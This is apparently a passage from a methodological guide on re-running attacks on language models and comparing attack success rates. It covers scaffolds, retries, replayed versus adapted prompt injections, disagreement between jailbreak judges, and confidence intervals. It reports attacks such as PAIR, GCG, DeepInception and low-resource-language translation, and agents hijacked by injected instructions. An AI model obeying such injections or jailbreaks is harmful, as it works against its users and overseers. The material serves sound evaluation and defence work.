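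The effects behind these averages differ widely between models. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, but Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly under 1 point. On the sycophancy items alone, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Even the multi-agent scaffold, which looks harmless on average, lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. A small average effect across models therefore doesn't justify leaving out part of the scaffold when re-running an attack on one model.

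The map-reduce result arose because most of the items were multiple-choice questions, and the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, half had recognisable options when they entered the scaffold, but almost none of the sub-questions did. The models then answered what was in effect a different question. A tester can find such a fault only by reading the exact text that reaches the model, because the settings file and the original question both look correct.

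Gringras put 220 items to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was higher in the open-ended form, by 19.6 percentage points on sycophancy and 4.8 on bias. The study scored the multiple-choice answers with an answer key and the open-ended answers with a language model, so the difference could come from the scoring method as well as the format.

Each scaffold in the study had its own internal prompts, so the measured effects are specific to these implementations. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the test pipeline and one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the effect of map-reduce to 5.6 points, which is still far too large to be noise.

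For an attack re-run, the tester should copy the system prompt word for word and treat having no system prompt as a separate setting. A scaffold that calls the model several times may use different system prompts for different calls. In Gringras's scaffolds, for example, some calls added to the benchmark's instructions and others replaced them. The message format covers how text is divided between system and user messages and how earlier turns are handled. Fang and colleagues suspect that this kind of detail caused their largest shortfall, where the attack ISA reached 56% against a published 72%. The repair step showed that the core logic already matched the original code, which left message formatting, default token limits and the way text was packed between the attack's two stages as likely causes.

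If a test gives the model tools, anyone re-running it needs to check whether the model used them. In Gringras's ReAct runs, only 3,517 of 14,441 records contain a tool call, so most of that comparison was between two ways of asking for a plain answer. A model also can't obey a prompt injection in a document it never opens. Rashidi found that GPT-4o-mini obeyed the injection on 12 of 20 tasks when it was in the first tool's output, but on only 4 of 20 when it was in the second's. In 13 of those last 20 runs, the agent finished before it reached the second tool. Among runs that reached the injection, the success rates were similar, at 12 of 18 and 4 of 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the injections in the first position, but in 9 of the 20 runs it called no tools.

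If a re-run of a prompt injection gives a lower success rate than the published one, the tester should first check in what share of runs the injection reached the model. A smaller share suggests a difference in the scaffold, the tool descriptions or the model's tendency to use tools. If the success rate also fell among the runs it did reach, that is better evidence that the model resists the attack.

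### Limits, retries and temperature

A turn limit affects the success rate only if some conversations reach it. Rashidi found success rates of 60%, 60% and 65% with limits of three, five and seven turns, but each task could be solved with three tool calls, so the limit cut little short. It is more likely to affect attacks that build up over a long conversation. The tester should record the share of conversations that end at the limit and suspect a mismatch if it differs from the share in the original test.

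A token limit can affect some models more than others. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) for direct answers and 2,048 for the scaffolds, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 everywhere. On the refusal benchmark, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged responses ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, compared with under 2% for GPT-5.2. Gringras also excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had hit the limit. In an attack test, a low limit may cut off a response before the harmful part and so lower the ASR. Providers usually report why a response ended, so cut-off responses are easy to count.

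Retries are a common source of inflated rates, because retrying after a refusal gives the attacker another attempt. Retrying after a network error does not, since it only replaces a response that never arrived. Fang and colleagues' biggest overshoot was on SATA-MLM, where they measured 88% against a published 68%. They attribute it partly to stronger retries, which reduced invalid responses and early refusals. Extra attempts appear in the log as requests with more calls than the stated number of attempts, excluding retries after technical errors.

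A scaffold that makes too many decisions for the model can hide the model's own behaviour. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-retrieval benchmark whose scaffold handled retries, duplicates and the final submission. Models from two laboratories both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the team left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, switching among the four scaffolds supplied with the benchmark changed one model's score by up to 0.267. These scores measure ability rather than attack success, but an attack on an agent also runs through a scaffold.

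The tester should use the published temperature for the target model and every helper model, and check that the provider accepts it. GPT-5.2, for instance, does not let users set a temperature, so Gringras repeated the main analysis without that model and found nearly the same effect for map-reduce (−7.4 points instead of −7.3). Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature matters more when the published figure counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts succeeds. Runs can still differ at a temperature of zero. In two of Rashidi's runs at that setting, the same agent called no tools on a task the first time and three the second.

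The tester should also check which model produced the responses. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the right model, the service used to reach it can affect the results. Gemini's multiple-choice answers were unreadable 3.0% of the time through the reseller OpenRouter, where the token limit applied, and 0.6% of the time through Google's own services. The tester should save the model identifier returned with each response, along with the date.

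### Replaying stored attacks or re-optimising them

Many attacks search for a prompt that works on a particular model. To test such an attack on a new model, the tester can replay the prompts that worked on the original model or run the search again. Replaying shows whether known attack prompts still work, while a new search shows how well the attack method works when the attacker can adapt to the new model. The results can differ so much that a reader needs to know which test a figure comes from.

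CAISI demonstrated this in January 2025 on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks. They tested them on other tasks, so the attacks' success could not depend on details of the tasks used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

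The October 2026 figures from Chen and colleagues cover seven models. The team first replayed injections, most of which it had found on live websites, on 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, an attacking system revised it based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task including the first. Replayed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks and revised ones on 31% to 95%.

This comparison mixes the effects of adaptation and extra attempts, since the replay had one attempt and the adaptive attack had up to 64. The formula from the previous section helps separate the two by giving the highest rate to expect from 64 independent repeats of the same injections without revision.

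| Target model | Replayed once | Ceiling for 64 repeats | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted rate is far above the ceiling, so repetition alone cannot explain it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the adapted rate is below the ceiling, and the figures don't show how much the revisions helped. The ceiling overestimates the effect of repetition because tasks differ in difficulty. A run that replayed each injection 64 times would measure that effect directly.

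Replaying also ranks the models misleadingly. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the replayed injections (0.59% against 2.05%) but was about three times as vulnerable to the adapted ones. A developer who compared two model versions by replay alone could mistake resistance to familiar text for general resistance.

Even on the original model, a replay can give a much lower success rate than the search did. Suppose each prompt has a 20% chance of success and the search tries up to ten per request. At least one prompt will succeed on about 89% of requests, and the search saves one successful prompt for each of them. Each saved prompt still has only a 20% chance of working again, so replaying each one once would succeed on about 18% of all requests. The rate drops because the search selected prompts that happened to succeed, not because the model changed.

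A re-run meant to reproduce a published figure should follow the original procedure. If the original test ran a search against the target model, the re-run needs the same search with the same budget. If it sent a fixed set of prompts, the re-run should send those prompts unchanged. When comparing an old and a new model, testers should ideally run both a new search and a replay, if money allows, and report the two rates separately. The control run on the old model has to use the same procedure as the run on the new one, because re-optimising the attack for the new model and only replaying prompts on the old one would give the new model a harder test.

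### Conditions to record

The tester should fill in this table for both runs before comparing any rates, and write "unknown" wherever the published source doesn't give a value. The tester should keep a separate record for the judge.

| Condition | What to record | Sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Dataset version, request identifiers, dropped requests | Category rates agree but the overall rate differs |
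| Attack code | Source and version, templates, changes made by the tester | Attack prompts differ in structure or length |
| Attack procedure | Replay or new search, and the model that the search targeted | A large drop on the original model |
| Budget | Attempts, refinement rounds, branches, stopping rule | Successes come after more or fewer attempts than in the original |
| Helper models | Name, version and settings of each model that writes prompts | Many requests without a usable attack prompt |
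| System prompt | Full text for every call, or "none" | A different refusal rate on the same requests without any attack |
| Message format | Exact text sent to the model, including earlier turns | Missing, repeated or misplaced text in the saved calls |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, permissions, position of any injection | The model calls tools or meets the injection less often |
| Turn limit | Maximum turns, and whether tool calls count as turns | More conversations end at the limit |
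| Token limit | Maximum length of a response, including hidden reasoning | Responses stop mid-sentence or come back empty |
| Retries | Events that trigger a retry, and the maximum number | More calls per request than the stated attempts |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning mode, rejected settings | Repeated responses vary much more or less than in the original |
| Model and route | Identifier returned with each response, provider, dates | Different identifiers or error rates within one run |

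## Matching the judge

A tester can match every condition in that table and still get a different rate, because the rate also depends on which responses the judge counts as successes. Two judges may disagree about the same 50 responses because they define success differently or because one makes more mistakes. The tester needs to separate these causes, since a judge's mistakes need correcting, while different definitions mean the two rates measure different quantities.

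### What each kind of judge counts as a success

| Judge | What it counts as a success | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Any response without a listed refusal phrase | Counting nonsense or off-topic text |
| Trained classifier | A response like the harmful examples in its training data | Misreading styles that the training data lacked |
| Language model with a rubric | A response that meets written criteria | Shifting with the model, the wording or the threshold |
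| Environment check | A change in the test environment, such as a deleted file or a sent email | Missing harm that leaves no trace where the check looks |
| Human | A response that fits the labelling guide | Varying between people and between guides |

Environment checks work well for prompt injections against agents, where the attacker wants the agent to take an action. They are of little use when the text itself is harmful. Under these checks, an attack also counts as failed if the agent tries to follow the injected instructions but does not succeed.

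Judges of the same kind can also differ. A general moderation classifier detects harmful content, so it may flag an insulting reply that ignores the request and pass a harmful answer in neutral language. The HarmBench classifier checks for the specific behaviour requested. Rubric judges differ too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares several, including JailbreakRadar, which accepts incomplete or fictionalised answers as long as they make useful progress towards the request. The rubric of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark from 2024, gives full marks only to specific and convincing answers.

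### One attack, 96.0% or 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests for each. They used three judges: a keyword rule, the trained classifier from Huang's study of Llama 2, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table pools results from the three target models, so each percentage is a share of 150 cases.

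| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a helper model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
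| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The team read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

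No judge is always the strictest. For DeepInception, the classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge found 56. The keyword rate is not an upper limit either. For in-context examples, the rubric judge counted 23 successes and the keyword rule counted 21, so at least two responses contained a refusal phrase and still passed the rubric.

Some of the gaps may come from how the team selected responses. Translation produced four responses per request, one for each language. The keyword rule required only one of them to pass. For the rubric judge, the team used the highest of the four scores, and for the classifier, it used only the response chosen by a separate scoring model.

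Changing the attempt budget reversed a ranking even with the same judge. On Vicuna, the rubric judge gave rewriting a 64% success rate and DeepInception 32%. The team then allowed DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut rewriting from five searches to one. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Cutting the searches changed both the number of responses and the way the rewriting attack searched, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

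The judges also disagreed on Llama 2 when there was no attack. All three gave it a rate of 0% with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, the keyword judge gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. One author's informal reading gave about 42%.

These results don't establish 2.7% as the true rate for translation, because the team did not repeat the complete experiment and had not validated Qwen3-30B as a judge against human labels. The team also used that model as a helper in the persuasion and PAIR attacks, so the final judge was not fully independent of them. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but weaker evidence about which ranking is right.

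### The 43% for Scots Gaelic

An earlier dispute over translation attacks was about the definition of success. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported a 43% attack success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. They sent 520 requests to GPT-4, labelled the responses by hand, and counted a response as a success if it engaged with the topic. GPT-4 engaged in 43.08% of cases, refused in 45.19% and gave an unclear response in 11.73%.

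*How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes the StrongREJECT team's attempt to reproduce this. The team sent GPT-4 the original paper's example, a translated request for instructions for making an explosive. The response opened much like the published excerpt, and the team at first thought the attack had worked, but the rest was vague and gave little or no useful information. The benchmark paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), called the outputs the team got "generally vacuous or incoherent".

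Neither account gives a new success rate for the 520 requests to compare with the 43%. A complete re-run with Yong's labelling guide could still have come close to 43%, because the guide counts a vague answer on the right topic as engagement. The StrongREJECT team asked whether the answer would help an attacker. Yong's abstract suggests that standard, which is stricter than the guide's, by describing the successful responses as providing "actionable items".

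Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, produced with 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each response for harmfulness, and the team rescaled the median rating to run from 0 to 1. On average, refusal-keyword matching scored responses 0.48 higher than the human raters did, and OpenAI's moderation classifier scored them 0.16 lower. The average scores from the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were both within about 0.01 of the human average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching also somewhat reversed the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

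A reversed ranking is possible because the jailbreaks that overcome refusals best also tend to make the answers worse. The team tested this by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. GPT-4o normally answered 75% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 15% when they were encoded in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore makes more mistakes on some attacks than on others.

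### The scale of the StrongREJECT score

The same rubric can give different rates if the code handles the scores differently. The StrongREJECT judge first checks whether the response is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is. The published method rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 and then averages the two, so a non-refusal with original ratings s and c scores (s + c − 2)/8.

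The version of *StrongREJECT* in Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, averages the ratings without rescaling them and gives the range as 0 to 5. A response that gets the lowest value for both ratings therefore scores 1 instead of 0.

| Response | Rescaled | Unscaled | Unscaled, divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-refusal, both ratings 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Non-refusal, both ratings 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
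| Non-refusal, both ratings 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Dividing by 5 does not fix the difference, because a response still gets credit just for not being a refusal. If a tester counts scores above 0.5 as successes, a response with two middling ratings fails on the rescaled version but passes after division by 5. On the unscaled version, every non-refusal passes, so the rubric only detects refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues disclose that the equation in the thesis behind their paper left out the rescaling, but their published averages suggest the code included it. Rescaled scores come in steps of one eighth, so an average over 50 requests must be a multiple of 0.0025, and all the published averages are. Dividing raw scores by 5 would give multiples of 0.002, and the 0.0150 published for translation on Llama 2 is not one.

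The threshold is less certain. On Vicuna, translation had three successes and an average score of 0.0350, for a total of 1.75 points. Three scores above 0.5 would total at least 1.875, so at least one counted success must have scored 0.5 or less, perhaps because the code accepted scores of exactly 0.5.

Other defaults differ too. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o as the judge and 324 requests, whereas Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and 313. The library skips judgments it can't parse, which shrinks the denominator. A paper that says only "we used StrongREJECT" therefore leaves several settings unspecified.

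### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose the two runs define success the same way and differ only in how often the judge mislabels an attempt. Let a be the true success rate, the rate that error-free labels would give. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes it labels as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures it labels as successes.

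Real successes make up a share a of the responses, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. Real failures make up the other 1 − a, of which the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a). The expected ASR is the sum:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If the true attack success rate is 60%, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 measures 0.57 + 0.02, or 59%. A judge with the same TPR and an FPR of 0.40 measures 0.57 + 0.16, or 73%. The two figures differ by 14 points even though the responses are identical.

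False positives matter most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.2%, like the one-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of only 1% gives a measured rate of about 1.2%, six times the true rate. At such low rates, a tester should have a person check every response that the judge flags, which is practical because there are few of them.

Repeated attempts add to the problem because the judge can make a mistake on each one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with an FPR of 1% and independent errors, a judge would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts, even if every attempt failed. A judge accurate enough for a one-attempt rate may therefore be useless for a 50-attempt rate.

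### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for a gives

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. For the lenient judge above, it gives (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 60%, which is the true rate.

The correction widens the interval. If the 73% comes from 50 requests, its 95% interval is roughly ±12 points. Dividing by 0.55 widens this to about ±22 points, even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice the tester estimates those rates from a hand-labelled sample, which adds more uncertainty. If the judge recognised 19 of 20 real successes in that sample and wrongly flagged 8 of 20 real failures, the interval around the corrected 60% grows to about ±29 points.

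*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this gets worse as the difference between TPR and FPR shrinks. When the two are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so the true success rate can't be recovered from its labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of a different classification task, the team used simulation to account for uncertainty in the error rates. The measured TPR was 61/70, and 91 of 94 negatives were labeled correctly. The team drew new error rates from these counts 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of the main data, and took the interval from the spread of the corrected results.

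More labels narrow the interval. In the invented example, uncertainty in the FPR widens the interval more than uncertainty in the TPR does, so the tester should label more failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labels between successes and failures to shorten the interval.

The correction can also produce an impossible, negative rate if the reported ASR is below the estimated FPR. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one dataset were negative, and the correction for that dataset depended on only three labelled examples of one class. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 faults, and no formula could recover them.

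A judge's error rates should be measured on the same unit as the rate they correct. The latter study measured a TPR only for patterns of faults, but its reported rate counted individual turns of conversation, so the team treated its correction as a rough illustration. Likewise, error rates per response do not correct an ASR that counts a request as broken if the attack succeeds in any of ten responses. The tester has to measure how often the judge misjudges a whole request.

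The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the runs. Suppose the old model has a true rate of 60% and usually refuses plainly when an attack fails, so the judge's false positive rate (FPR) is 0.05 and the reported rate is 59%. The new model has a true rate of 30%, but it gives long, vague answers when an attack fails, which raises the FPR to 0.40. The reported rate is then 56.5%, so a 30-point improvement appears as 2.5 points. Correcting with the old model's error rates gives 57%, which is just as wrong but looks more trustworthy. The tester therefore needs separate error rates for each model, and for each attack if there are several.

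### Judge accuracy on new attacks and models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on the attack and the model. The team ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacks included repeatedly sampling responses to the plain request, and Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. A trained version of the StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it flagged as harmful. They used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance or more as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked.

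They judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) to be harmful, and the other 78% were false positives. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) The team then tested four more judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Adjusting the threshold did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time on Llama, depending on the attack.

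Combining judges did not correct their errors, because the judges tended to fail on the same responses. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The team corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. The correction ignores successes that the judge missed, and it can lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, since only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The team recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

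The near-random accuracy was measured on responses that are hard to judge. One judge had already flagged all of them, so they included few of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had passed as safe, so a TPR or FPR for all responses can't be calculated from the study.

Mu found much higher accuracy in September 2026. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same language model for the five judges that need one. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, did best with 92.3%. The second set had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with the refusals removed, and human labellers had called 73 of them (22.1%) successful. The published percentages imply these counts:

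| Judge | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | ASR by this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

All three rates are close to 22.1%, although the JailbreakBench judge made three times as many errors as JADES. The JailbreakBench judge's false positives and false negatives largely cancelled out, but they might not with a different attack. An ASR that agrees with human labels is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

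Removing refusals cannot fully explain the low accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because judges did well on Mu's second set, which also had no refusals. The selection by a first judge, the different attacks and models, and the labelling guides may all have contributed. Mu's figures are also limited, because JADES came from the same team as the first dataset and Mu did not run every judge in its original form. The HarmBench classifier was right 88% of the time on one set and 45% on part of another, so a tester can't rely on an accuracy figure from either paper for their own test.

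### When the judge gets a new version

A language-model judge can also change between runs if its developer replaces it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026), Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score 348 research proposals using the same prompt. They expressed each shift in scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread, and checked it on 48 chosen test items and on a larger pool.

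Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.31 SD on the test items and 0.33 SD on the pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 SD on the test items but only 0.11 SD on the pool, where the interval included zero. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so reading a few explanations would not have revealed the fault. Of the proposals the old version had placed in the top 30%, 59% dropped out.

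Hosted models also differed in both directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the test items, and DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model by 0.42 SD.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before anyone adopts a new judge. If most scores have collapsed to one value, the tester should not use the new judge. If the order of items has changed by more than it varies between runs of the old version, the tester should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scale may be enough.

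These judges were scoring research proposals, so the sizes of the shifts do not carry over to jailbreaks. Even within the study, the Mistral judge collapsed on proposals but worked properly on code reviews. A tester has to run the audit on harmful requests and responses like those in the test.

### The procedure

1. **Pin the judge.** The tester records the exact version, the full prompt, the temperature, the code that extracts the score, the threshold and the treatment of unreadable verdicts. A judge that runs on the tester's own computer is easier to keep unchanged than one behind a provider's interface.
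2. **Score the same saved responses with the old and the new judge.** Any difference then comes from the judges, because the target model has no part in it. Running the old judge twice shows how much it disagrees with itself.
3. **Hand-label a sample for each model.** The sample should include responses that the judge called failures as well as those it called successes. The labellers should not see the model's name, the attack or the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, which the team acknowledges could pull the human labels towards it.
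4. **Report disagreement in both directions.** The net difference alone can hide most of it.

Suppose the old judge gives the familiar 36 successes on 50 saved responses and a new judge gives 38. The rates are 72% and 76%, which looks like close agreement. The individual labels are as follows:

| | New judge: success | New judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge: success | 31 | 5 |
| Old judge: failure | 7 | 7 |

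The judges disagree on 12 of the 50 responses, or 24%. The tester should read all 12 to see whether the judges define success differently or are making ordinary mistakes. Reading only these would not give an error rate for either judge, because both can be wrong about the other 38.

The random sample in step 3 does give one, and it also allows a simpler correction than the formula. Suppose a judge reports 73% on a large run. A person checks 32 randomly chosen successes and confirms 25 (78%), then checks 27 randomly chosen failures and finds 3 real successes (11%). The estimated true rate is 0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.11, or about 60%. Multiplying the 73% by the 78% precision alone would give 57%. The tester repeats both checks for the other model instead of reusing the 78% and 11%.

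If the original judge is no longer available, or the original judges were people, the tester can ask the authors for their saved responses and labels and check how often the replacement judge agrees with those labels. Without them, the tester can hand-label both models' responses under the published definition, but has to list the judge as an unmatched condition when comparing the result with the published rate.

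## Putting a confidence interval on each rate

Once the judge is fixed, the tester can look at the counts. Suppose the re-run of the invented attack succeeds on 28 of 50 requests (56%), while the published result was 36 of 50 (72%). Both percentages are estimates from small samples, so the tester first works out how precise each one is.

### The binomial model

The standard model treats a run as n independent trials, each with the same probability p of success. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, and the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With an underlying rate of 60% and 50 requests, the standard deviation is 6.9 percentage points.

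The binomial model can hold even when requests differ in difficulty. If the tester picks requests at random from a larger pool and samples one response to each, every trial has the same chance of success before the pick, equal to the average over the pool. The model fails when several trials use the same request, when some requests are near-copies of others, or when the results determine the number of trials.

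For an ASR that allows up to K attempts per request, the trial is the request, so n is the number of requests.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

One way to build a confidence interval is to test every possible underlying rate and keep those consistent with the data. The score test calculates how many standard deviations separate the measured rate from a candidate rate, using the standard deviation that would apply if the candidate were true. At the 95% level, the tester keeps every candidate within z = 1.96 standard deviations of the measured rate.

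The published result is 36 successes in 50 attempts, or 72%. If the underlying rate were 60%, the standard deviation would be 6.9 points and the measured rate would be 1.73 standard deviations away, so 60% is inside the interval. A rate of 58% is outside it, because the distance is 2.01. At the upper end, 82% is inside (1.84) and 83% is outside (2.07). The lower limit is therefore between 58% and 60%, and the upper limit is between 82% and 83%.

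Algebra gives the exact limits. Write p̂ for the measured rate and p₀ for the candidate. At each limit the distance is exactly z standard deviations, so

(p̂ − p₀)² = z² p₀(1 − p₀)/n.

Collecting the terms in p₀ gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n) p₀² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p₀ + p̂² = 0.

Its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

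The interval is easier to calculate by hand from the number of successes, x. Its centre is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), and its half-width is z √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)/(n + z²). For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84.

| Step | 36 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre: (x + 1.92)/53.84 | 70.43% | 55.57% |
| x(n − x)/n | 10.08 | 12.32 |
| Add 0.96 and take the square root | 3.323 | 3.644 |
| Half-width: multiply by 1.96/53.84 | 12.10 points | 13.27 points |
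| 95% Wilson interval | 58.3% to 82.5% | 42.3% to 68.8% |

The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. A simpler method, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds exactly two of each and then applies the textbook formula. For 36 successes in 50 attempts, it gives 58.2% to 82.5%.

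The two Wilson intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't show whether the rates match. That requires an interval for the difference between them. A larger sample narrows the interval for each rate. At the same 72%, 18 of 25 would give an interval from 52.4% to 85.7%, and 72 of 100 would give 62.5% to 79.9%.

### The textbook interval and its alternatives

The formula in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It uses the standard deviation at the measured rate rather than at each candidate rate. This makes little difference for 36 of 50, where the Wald interval is 59.6% to 84.4%.

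The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals makes a large difference when an attack rarely works. For 1 success in 50, the Wald interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. The Wald interval's lower limit is impossible, and its upper limit is much too low. A reader could conclude that the attack almost certainly succeeds on fewer than 6% of requests when 10% is still compatible with the data. With 50 requests, the Wald interval extends below zero for one to three successes.

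In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the Wald formula for large samples. They drew 100 underlying rates at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) at each rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

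Two methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, came close to the target at every size. The Bayesian method starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates this with the counts. After x successes in n trials, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 36 successes in 50 trials, this gives 58.3% to 82.5%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place.

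The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses binomial probabilities directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the underlying rate. This guarantee makes the interval wider. For 36 successes out of 50, it runs from 57.5% to 83.8%, and Bowyer and colleagues found it generally wider than necessary.

These figures average over all underlying rates, which hides the worst cases. The binomial formula gives the coverage for a single rate. With an underlying rate of 2% and 50 requests, the Wald interval contains the true rate 64% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. The Wald interval does badly because 36% of such runs have no successes, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 0.

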